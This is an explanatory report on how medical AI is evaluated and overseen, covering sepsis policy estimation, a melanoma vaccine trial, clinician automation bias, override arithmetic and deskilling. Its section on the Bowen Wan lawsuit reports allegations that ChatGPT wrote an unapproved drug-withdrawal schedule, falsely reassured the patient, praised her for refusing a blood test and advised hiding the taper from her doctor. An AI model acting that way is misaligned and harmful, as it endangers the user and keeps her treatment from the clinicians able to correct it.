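Off-policy evaluation is a more rigorous way to judge a policy from the records of patients treated under a different one. In its basic form, researchers find patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done and see how those patients fared. This is difficult for sepsis because a patient needs many decisions in a row and survival is known only at the end, so the whole sequence has to match.

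Suppose the policy agrees with what clinicians did at each of ten steps with probability 0.7, and agreement at one step does not affect the next. The share of records that follow the policy throughout is:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

That is 2.8%, or about 280 of 10,000 patients. The number falls quickly as the stay gets longer or agreement gets weaker.

| Chance of agreement at each step | Matching patients after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
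|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,216 |
| 0.7 | 1,681 | 282 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 313 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

In the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, 21% of the patients died. Estimating that rate from 282 patients would give a margin of error of almost five percentage points either way, compared with less than one point from all 10,000. With only 282 patients, a policy that saved two lives in every 100 could easily look harmful.

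The problem is worst for the policies that would change care most, because fewer patient records match what they recommend. A policy that copied clinicians would have many matching records but wouldn't improve care. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians gave neither fluid nor vasopressor about 25% of the time and gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time, while every learned policy left patients untreated less often.

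The matching patients are not a fair sample either, because some sequences of treatment are rarer than others. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each matching patient a weight:

w = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀)

Here p₁ is the probability that clinicians would choose the treatment they gave at step 1, and so on. If all ten probabilities are 0.7, the weight is about 35. If one of the ten treatments was one that clinicians choose only 5% of the time, the weight is about 500. This patient then counts as much as 14 patients with a weight of 35, so whether he lived or died can greatly change the estimate.

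Gottesman and colleagues tried several versions of this method on a learned sepsis policy. They scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount for longer stays. On this scale, the doctors' actual results scored about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50. The simplest estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range, which made them useless. An estimate from a statistical model of the patients was much steadier, but it put the policy's score at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care early. One method that combined the two approaches gave the learned policy a higher score than the doctors, but a method that did not use the model showed no such advantage.

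#### What the records leave out

More records would reduce the random error but would not reveal what doctors knew but never wrote down. If a doctor gives extra fluid to a patient who looks grey, and the patient dies, the algorithm may wrongly attribute the death to the fluid because the record doesn't mention how the patient looked. Statistics alone cannot show that a record includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

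Gottesman and colleagues saw a related error in policies they had trained themselves, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had hardly any examples of patients this ill who went without treatment, so it rated an untested option above one with a known high death rate. A clinician would spot that mistake at once, but she would be less likely to spot a slightly wrong dose for a less sick patient.

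Small technical choices also changed the advice. The researchers sorted patients into 100 groups by similarity and learned a treatment policy, then repeated the procedure four times with the same data and method but different random starting points. The repeated runs agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. A clinician given one of these recommendations would have no way of knowing that another run would probably have advised something else.

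Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped build the AI Clinician, were among the researchers who published these warnings, months before the system appeared. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) later gave more details of the method and described the system as a demonstration of how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations.

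No published randomised trial seems to have shown that patients survive more often when their doctors have the AI Clinician's advice. Later work has mostly tested how doctors respond to such advice in written cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts scored the possible treatments for each case, and the researchers counted how often critical care physicians chose the highest-scoring one. This is a sensible way to study doctors' decisions, but it judges them by expert opinion, which a learned policy is supposed to improve on.

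Eight years after the AI Clinician, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still advises treating most outputs of such algorithms as hypotheses rather than prescriptions. Doctors cannot ethically try every possible treatment policy on patients, but an analysis of old records can rule out obviously bad ones and suggest which are worth testing in a trial.

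### Personalised cancer vaccines

A personalised cancer vaccine is made for one patient, but a randomised trial can still test it. Despite the name, it treats people who already have cancer. Merck and Moderna (2026) design theirs, intismeran autogene, by comparing the patient's tumour DNA with their normal DNA to find the tumour's mutations. An algorithm then selects up to 34 neoantigens, protein fragments that result from these mutations. The vaccine carries mRNA instructions for making the fragments, so that the immune system learns to attack cells that display them.

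Selecting the fragments means predicting whether the cell will make each one and display it on its surface, and whether the patient's T cells, which kill infected and cancerous cells, will recognise it. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development*, show that these predictions often fail. In a pancreatic cancer trial of a different vaccine, only 25 of the 230 selected neoantigens (11%) drew a measurable T-cell response. Half of the 16 patients responded to at least one. Other trials had much higher rates, but they used different vaccines and different tests.

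The latest evidence comes from INTerpath-001, a phase 3 trial whose full results Merck and Moderna released on 22 October 2026. The trial enrolled 1,137 patients whose surgeons had completely removed a high-risk melanoma, a type of skin cancer. All of them received pembrolizumab, a standard immunotherapy drug. Two-thirds also received the vaccine, and the rest received a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was in which group.

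After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive with no recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the others. That is about one fewer recurrence or death for every eight patients vaccinated. Over the whole trial, the vaccine cut the rate of recurrence or death by 42% (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). It cut the rate of distant spread or death by 38%. Severe side effects were about equally common in the two groups, at 14.2% and 13.4%.

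The vaccine made no difference in the first six months, while patients were still receiving their injections. After that, it cut the rate of recurrence or death by 58%. A delay would be expected if the immune system needs time to respond, but the later comparison includes only patients who survived the first six months without a recurrence.

The companies report a favourable trend in survival, but the data are not yet mature enough to show whether vaccinated patients live longer. Luis Álvarez-Vallina of Spain's National Cancer Research Centre warned in MercoPress' *A personalized mRNA therapy passes a phase 3 melanoma trial* (2026) that the trial's result may not carry over to other cancers, because melanoma provokes the immune system more than most tumours do. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, questioned the vaccine's value because giving immunotherapy before surgery may work about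 as well at lower cost, according to Steinzor's *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (2026).

INTerpath-001 tested the whole procedure, from sequencing the tumour to injecting the product. It is strong evidence that the procedure helps melanoma patients on average, and it did not require anyone to understand why the algorithm chose each fragment. The trial does not show how much of the benefit comes from the algorithm, because no group received fragments selected in a simpler way. It also cannot show whether the 34 fragments chosen for a particular patient were good ones. Doctors can test that patient's blood for a T-cell response, but only after vaccination.

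A bad selection of fragments is less dangerous than a bad insulin dose. If most of them do nothing, the patient still receives pembrolizumab and may benefit from the others. But as with any AI system, the companies would need new evidence if they changed the selection algorithm.

### When radiotherapy's checks would work elsewhere

Physicists can check a radiotherapy plan because everyone agrees before treatment starts on what it should achieve. The doctor has prescribed a dose, a different program can calculate the dose the plan will deliver, and detectors can measure that dose without risk to the patient. The department also has days to do this and staff with the authority to stop the treatment. Other computed treatments meet only some of these conditions.

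| Condition | Radiotherapy | Insulin delivery | Learned sepsis dosing | Cancer vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | Prescribed dose | Glucose range | Disputed | Immune response, hard to predict |
| Independent method | Second dose calculation | Fingerprick test | Another policy, perhaps trained on the same records | Another prediction program, perhaps trained on the same data |
| Test before treatment | Yes, on a block or water tank | Only of the device in general | No | Of the product's contents, not its effect |
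| Time for a check | Days | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Weeks |
| When the effect shows | Weeks to years | Hours | Days, and the cause is unclear | Weeks for T cells, years for recurrence |

The physicists' checks in the table confirm that the patient will receive the prescribed dose, but not that it is the best dose for that patient. A wrong prescription would still harm people even if the plan were delivered perfectly. Doctors chose the usual doses after decades of trials and experience with groups of patients.

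The check on the calculation is the part of the practice that transfers most easily. A hospital that used learned sepsis dosing could have a separate program confirm the patient's weight, convert the units and block any dose outside a range its doctors had set. The program would catch a tenfold error, but it would not show whether the patient needed more vasopressor and less fluid. To answer that, researchers would have to randomise patients to care with or without the dosing policy, as they did with the vaccine.

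Checks also take time. Measuring a plan takes a physicist away from other work, and waiting for a third opinion may delay a cancer patient's treatment. Requiring a clinician to approve every insulin adjustment would make the pumps useless, and people with diabetes would go back to calculating their own doses, with more errors and worse sleep. For fast, repeated decisions, it makes more sense to test the system thoroughly beforehand, limit what it can deliver and review the results often than to check each dose.

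### The Bowen Wan lawsuit

A general chatbot can also compute a treatment plan, and no physicist or prescriber has to see it. On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, filed a wrongful-death suit in San Francisco against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They accuse the company of negligence, defective product design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

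Wan had severe epilepsy and took 400 mg a day of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. She was about to lose her job at Amazon and worried that the drug was affecting her speech in job interviews. The suit alleges that in January 2026 ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, gave her a day-by-day schedule for reducing the dose to zero in about 25 days. No doctor had approved it. Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told *The New York Times* that he would not have considered taking her off the drug, given her medical history.

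The newspaper reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). As her dose fell, she described confusion, lost time and sensations like those of her earlier seizures. She raised concerns about the plan at least 158 times, and the chatbot reportedly told her at one point that she was "absolutely not to worry". She took her last dose around 10 February and died about two days later. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. This can also happen to people who take their medicine, so a court would have to decide whether the taper caused her death.

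An ordinary blood test could have shown how far her drug level had fallen, and her doctors could have told her that the plan was dangerous. The suit alleges that ChatGPT praised her for refusing the blood test and advised her not to mention the reduction at an appointment. If that is true, ChatGPT helped hide the treatment it had computed from the people who could have stopped it.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. The company said that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. It had not yet answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT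 Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have prevented the death by making advice on prescription medicines off-limits. They point to the company's published rules for its models, which don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. Millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health, and a complete ban would leave some of them without an answer when they need to know what to do about a missed dose. A narrower rule could let the chatbot explain how a medicine works but require it to refer users to the prescriber or a pharmacist, rather than write a schedule for stopping the medicine.

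## How often do clinicians catch a wrong recommendation, and when does overriding help?

With most AI medical systems, the last safeguard is a clinician who sees the output and can reject it. This arrangement, often called a "human in the loop", protects patients only if clinicians reject wrong outputs far more readily than right ones. Researchers have planted errors in the AI's advice to test whether clinicians do this.

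### Experiments with planted errors

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

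| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that had a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions could have raised the figures in the first column. Sánchez adds that the imaginary product made far more errors than real ones do, and that no patient suffered if a radiologist made a mistake.

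AI can also mislead a reader by failing to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases in which the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is directly relevant to screening programmes that give most scans to one radiologist and an AI system, because no second radiologist would look for a cancer that both had missed.

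Clinicians did better with an older kind of automation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They may have done better here because atrial fibrillation has fairly definite signs on the tracing, while a BI-RADS rating depends more on judgement.

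Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI might help them catch its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a trial to measure automation bias in physicians who used ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

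NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. All participants had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

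A larger trial of similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. Its 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). No group received error-free advice, so it is unclear how much of the loss caused by the errors the warning prevented. The traffic light would help less with mistakes that different models share.

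Doctors who agree with a wrong AI suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not. Much of the agreement therefore came from cases that were hard for both doctors and software, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

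Overall, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But the comparison favoured the assistant, because doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with the assistant's maker.

### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

One cause is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement. Anchoring can affect AI models too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, examined 58 cases from a trial in which a clinician and an AI system each proposed diagnoses. When the AI was given the clinician's answer first, its own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI went first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%. An AI second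 opinion is therefore not an independent check if the AI has already been given the clinician's opinion.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written entirely by people but labelled some of it as AI output. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whether or not it carried the AI label, so teaching doctors to distrust computers would address only part of the problem.

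Clinicians also defer more when advice is hard to check, and trainees and non-specialists are especially likely to defer, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An endoscopist can check a marked polyp by looking at that spot, but a physician checking a complicated patient's diagnosis must redo most of the reasoning, which removes much of the benefit of asking the AI. Explanations do not reliably help. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the software displayed a visual explanation.

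Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. A doctor who reviews 50 outputs a day from a system that is 98% accurate sees one error a day on average. If the system is 99.9% accurate, she sees one every 20 working days, after approving 999 correct outputs. None of the experiments with planted errors tested error rates this low. The advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms and half of the written cases. Participants who noticed frequent errors may have become suspicious, so clinicians in ordinary practice could catch a smaller share.

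Time pressure may affect the size of clinicians' errors more than how often they defer to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the software 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. These harmful switches made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The sample was too small for firm statistical tests.

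Disagreeing on the record can also expose clinicians to legal liability. Sánchez notes that they may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a right one. If the patient later does badly, a dismissed alert remains in the file as evidence against the doctor. This could push doctors to agree or to order an extra test to protect themselves, though Sánchez treats the extra testing as an untested hypothesis.

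### When clinicians reject good advice

Clinicians can also ignore a system that is more accurate than they are. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The adjusted difference was two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

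The physicians had access to an AI system that diagnosed much better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

Later trials have been more favourable to human–AI teams. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh and colleagues, this time on treatment decisions. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not necessarily do better than GPT-4 alone.

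Everett and colleagues then reused the first trial's cases and scoring to test a customised version of GPT-4, which compared the clinician's diagnoses with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised both sets. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. The better procedure therefore gave clinicians much of the benefit missing from the earlier trial. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from clinicians working with it, so there was still no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI.

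Advice can raise average scores and still do harm in some cases. When the AI gave the second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. This is a much better ratio than in *Stuck on Suggestions*, where harmful changes of mind outnumbered helpful ones.

Radiologists have shown a similar reluctance to use good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, yet seeing its output did not improve their average performance. His team attributes this to "automation neglect", meaning the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. The AI helped most when the doctor was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. When the AI's confidence was low, its advice made performance worse.

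The best evidence from ordinary care comes from the randomised trial at Penda Health in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues had an expert panel review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The panel judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

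The panel judged that clinicians handled the alert unjustifiably in 716 cases. Even if clinicians had mishandled every neutral or unsafe alert, at least 634 of those cases would have involved good advice. The usual problem at Penda was therefore that clinicians didn't act on good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. However, the panel may have been too harsh, because it reviewed records while the clinicians had seen the patients.

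In another trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs of copying by trying to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. They did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying, though the notes would look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

*AI Consilium* also cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians using language models did better on average than unaided clinicians on several measures of diagnosis. The results varied widely, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. Comparing these two groups shows whether a hospital should use the AI at all, but judging whether clinicians should be able to override it requires comparing clinicians who use the AI with the AI alone.

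### A formula for override

Suppose a clinician reviews every output of an AI system and each output is either right or wrong.

- a is the AI's accuracy.
- c is the share of the AI's errors that the clinician corrects.
- f is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the clinician spoils by overriding them.

The final decision is right if the AI was right and the clinician left its output alone, or if the AI was wrong and the clinician corrected it. The accuracy of the two together is therefore:

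joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Overriding the AI raises accuracy if the clinician corrects more errors than she introduces. This happens when (1 − a)c > af, where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors she corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs she replaces with wrong ones. If c is 40% and f is 3%, for example, overriding raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 93% of the time.

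| Per 1,000 patients | AI 90% accurate | AI 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs the clinician spoils | 27 | about 29 |
| Joint accuracy | 91.3% | 95.9% |

The clinician is equally skilled in both columns, but she raises the first system's accuracy and lowers the second's, because the second has fewer errors for her to correct and more correct outputs for her to wrongly change. She breaks even when the AI's accuracy is c ÷ (c + f), where c is the share of errors she corrects and f is the share of correct outputs she makes wrong. Here that is 93%. To avoid lowering the 98% system's accuracy, she would have to wrongly change fewer than one in 120 of its correct outputs.

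The 2023 mammography experiment allows a rough estimate, from real radiologists, of the break-even accuracy, which is the AI accuracy at which overrides correct as many errors as they introduce. Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7% of right ones, so their break-even accuracy was about 72%. For inexperienced radiologists, it was about 49%. These figures are probably too low for practice, because a radiologist who chose the neighbouring BI-RADS category was scored as wrong even if the patient would have had the same care.

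The values of c and f also depend on what clinicians see. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI answers by how willing they were to rely on them. They failed to rank a correct answer first 37 times when it came from a model without tools, but only five times when it came from a model using tools whose results they could verify. They ranked a wrong answer first 67 times without tools and 49 times with them. The tools did more to keep physicians from rejecting correct answers than to help them catch wrong ones.

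The formula treats c and f as fixed, but they may change as AI improves. The remaining errors may be subtler, and clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so c could fall. But clinicians who learn that a system is usually right may also override it less often, which would reduce f. A hospital therefore cannot apply values measured with GPT-4 to a model several generations newer.

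### When some errors matter more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which can give the wrong answer in medicine. To allow for severity, let H be the average harm from the errors the clinician corrects and K the average harm from the errors she introduces. Override then reduces total harm if:

(1 − a) × c × H > a × f × K

With the 98% system, the clinician corrects eight errors per 1,000 patients and introduces about 29. Overriding still reduces harm if the errors she corrects are more than about 3.7 times as harmful as those she introduces.

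Suppose the software calculates drug doses. Two of the eight errors the clinician corrects are tenfold overdoses, each counted as 100 points of harm, and the other six are slightly wrong doses, counted as one point each. The 29 errors she introduces are also slightly wrong doses. Her overrides prevent 206 points of harm and cause 29, even though they lower accuracy from 98% to 95.9%. Clinicians may be good at catching the most dangerous dosing errors because those doses often look strange.

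Now suppose the software looks for strokes on brain scans. The eight errors she corrects are false alarms, each of which would have caused one point of harm. Of the 29 correct outputs she overrides, 28 lead to an unnecessary repeat scan, also one point each, but the other is a real stroke that she dismisses, which counts as 100 points. She prevents eight points of harm and causes 128. When the system is only 90% accurate, her overrides raise accuracy, but they still increase total harm if the errors she introduces are, on average, more than about 1.5 times as harmful as those she corrects.

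A hospital should therefore record which recommendations clinicians override and what happens to those patients, because an overall override rate cannot distinguish the dosing example from the stroke example.

### The dispute over the human in the loop

Clinicians have information that software lacks. AI Consult receives only what the clinical officer has typed, and the assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested received only the conversation. Neither could detect that a patient was too frightened to mention a symptom. A clinician may also know that a patient prefers a less effective treatment with fewer side effects. Such information should raise c and reduce f.

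The use of written cases also weakens the argument from GPT-4's score of 92%, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A model that does better than doctors when given those facts may do worse when it has to gather them itself. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how well AI would perform with no clinician involved.

The argument against relying on clinicians is that people are bad at monitoring machines that are usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes the same problem in aviation, where users overlook faults that an automated system fails to flag. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are not enough humans anyway.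 Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says in the same article that physicians will not check every summary and citation an AI produces.

On this view, a reviewer who approves nearly everything is worse than none, because a hospital may accept a product with a reviewer that it would never allow to work alone. Companies would have to show that an autonomous system was safe without a reviewer, and some have tried. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous eye-screening system in 900 people with diabetes. With no specialist checking its results, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease it screened for and cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set in advance for the FDA.

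The evidence supports critics of mandatory clinician review for frequent decisions in which the software is very accurate and has all the relevant information. Reviewing each of these decisions probably uses up clinicians' time and could make care worse. The evidence supports the clinicians when the patient differs from what the record shows. Much of medicine falls between these two situations, so it makes sense to choose which cases people review.

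Rajpurkar proposes that AI should handle the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. In a simpler version, clinicians review only the outputs the AI is uncertain about. Suppose an AI is 99% accurate on the 80% of cases where it is confident and 60% accurate on the other 20%. Let c and f again be 0.4 and 0.03.

| Clinician reviews | Overall accuracy |
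|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.2% |
| Every case | 92.0% |
| Only the uncertain cases | 94.0% |

Selective review does best because clinicians spend their time where the AI makes most of its mistakes. It works only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy, and a confident error would reach the patient without a clinician's review. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding the AI's doubtful outputs reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more patients who had the condition.

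### Stopping the service

The power to halt a whole service needs a separate justification, because it does not depend on anyone catching a particular error. Clinicians who are unreliable at judging individual cases can still provide a useful warning together.

Suppose a hospital's AI produces 1,000 outputs a week, and its clinicians again override 40% of the wrong ones (c = 0.4) and 3% of the correct ones (f = 0.03). When the AI is 98% accurate, they override about 37 outputs a week, and most of those overrides are mistakes. If a bad update cuts the AI's accuracy to 90%, they override about 67. Random variation would rarely move the weekly total by more than about 12, so the increase would be noticeable in the hospital's data within days. A doctor who sees 50 of those outputs a week would go from about two overrides to three, and probably wouldn't notice the change.

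Automation bias weakens this alarm. If clinicians corrected only 5% of errors and wrongly overrode 0.5% of correct outputs, weekly overrides would rise from about six to between nine and ten, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez suggests studying override rates as a safety indicator but says the idea needs validation.

Some faults would not show up in overrides. Clinicians using Epic's first sepsis model saw alerts one patient at a time, so, as Sánchez points out, they could not judge its performance across a population. Someone with the authority to act has to look at outcomes for all patients. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 participants and could recommend suspending the trial. The researchers had to report every death and other serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours.

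A hospital that stops using a faulty AI system also loses any benefit the system still provided. Suppose clinicians are right 75% of the time without AI, about the average score in the trial by Everett and colleagues. With a c of 0.4 and an f of 0.03, they would do better with the AI as long as its accuracy stayed above about 61%. Managers might reasonably stop using it much sooner if the new errors were dangerous or if they did not know how far accuracy had fallen. The comparison assumes that clinicians can still reach 75% on their own after years of working with the system.

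## Do clinicians lose the ability to work without AI?

A health service can lose its ability to work without AI in three ways. An expert's skill can fade because she rarely uses it. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. A hospital may also stop employing enough people who have it, even if those who remain are as good as ever. The expert might recover her skill with some practice, but the trainee would need teaching from the start and the hospital would need years to recruit.

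*Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual explanation for fading skill, which is that clinicians who delegate a task to software get fewer chances to repeat it and learn from corrections. Colonoscopy is a good way to test this because clinics already record how often doctors find adenomas, which can become cancerous.

### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, whether the software was on depended on the appointment date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used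 to the software.

The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might partly explain it. His team suggests that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it, and cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while AI was on. A lapse of attention seems more likely than a lost skill, because the endoscopists averaged only about 40 AI-assisted examinations each in the period analysed, which is hardly enough to erase decades of experience.

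AI may not have caused the fall. When the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had any AI, so something else may have changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no record of inspection times.

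The fall was also much larger among the five women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women's initial rate may simply have been unusually high. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, as before. Sánchez classes the study's finding as a "signal", meaning it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it.

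If the fall is real, some randomised trials of assisted detection have exaggerated AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in these trials may do worse than usual in the unassisted examinations because they use AI in the others. The Danish trial that switched AI on and off every two weeks could have had this problem.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

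AI raised the share of patients in whom the inexperienced group found a polyp from 31.9% to 39.5%, but made no significant difference to the experienced group. After the researchers removed the AI, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original rate.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
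| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | A polyp of any type, 5 mm or larger |
| AI use at the time of the later examinations | On other days | None |
| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

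An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found less after exposure to AI. To see how large a loss the Norwegian result allows, take the lower end of the interval for experienced endoscopists:

- odds before AI: 0.283 ÷ 0.717 ≈ 0.395
- odds after AI, at worst: 0.395 × 0.76 ≈ 0.300
- detection after AI, at worst: 0.300 ÷ 1.300 ≈ 23%

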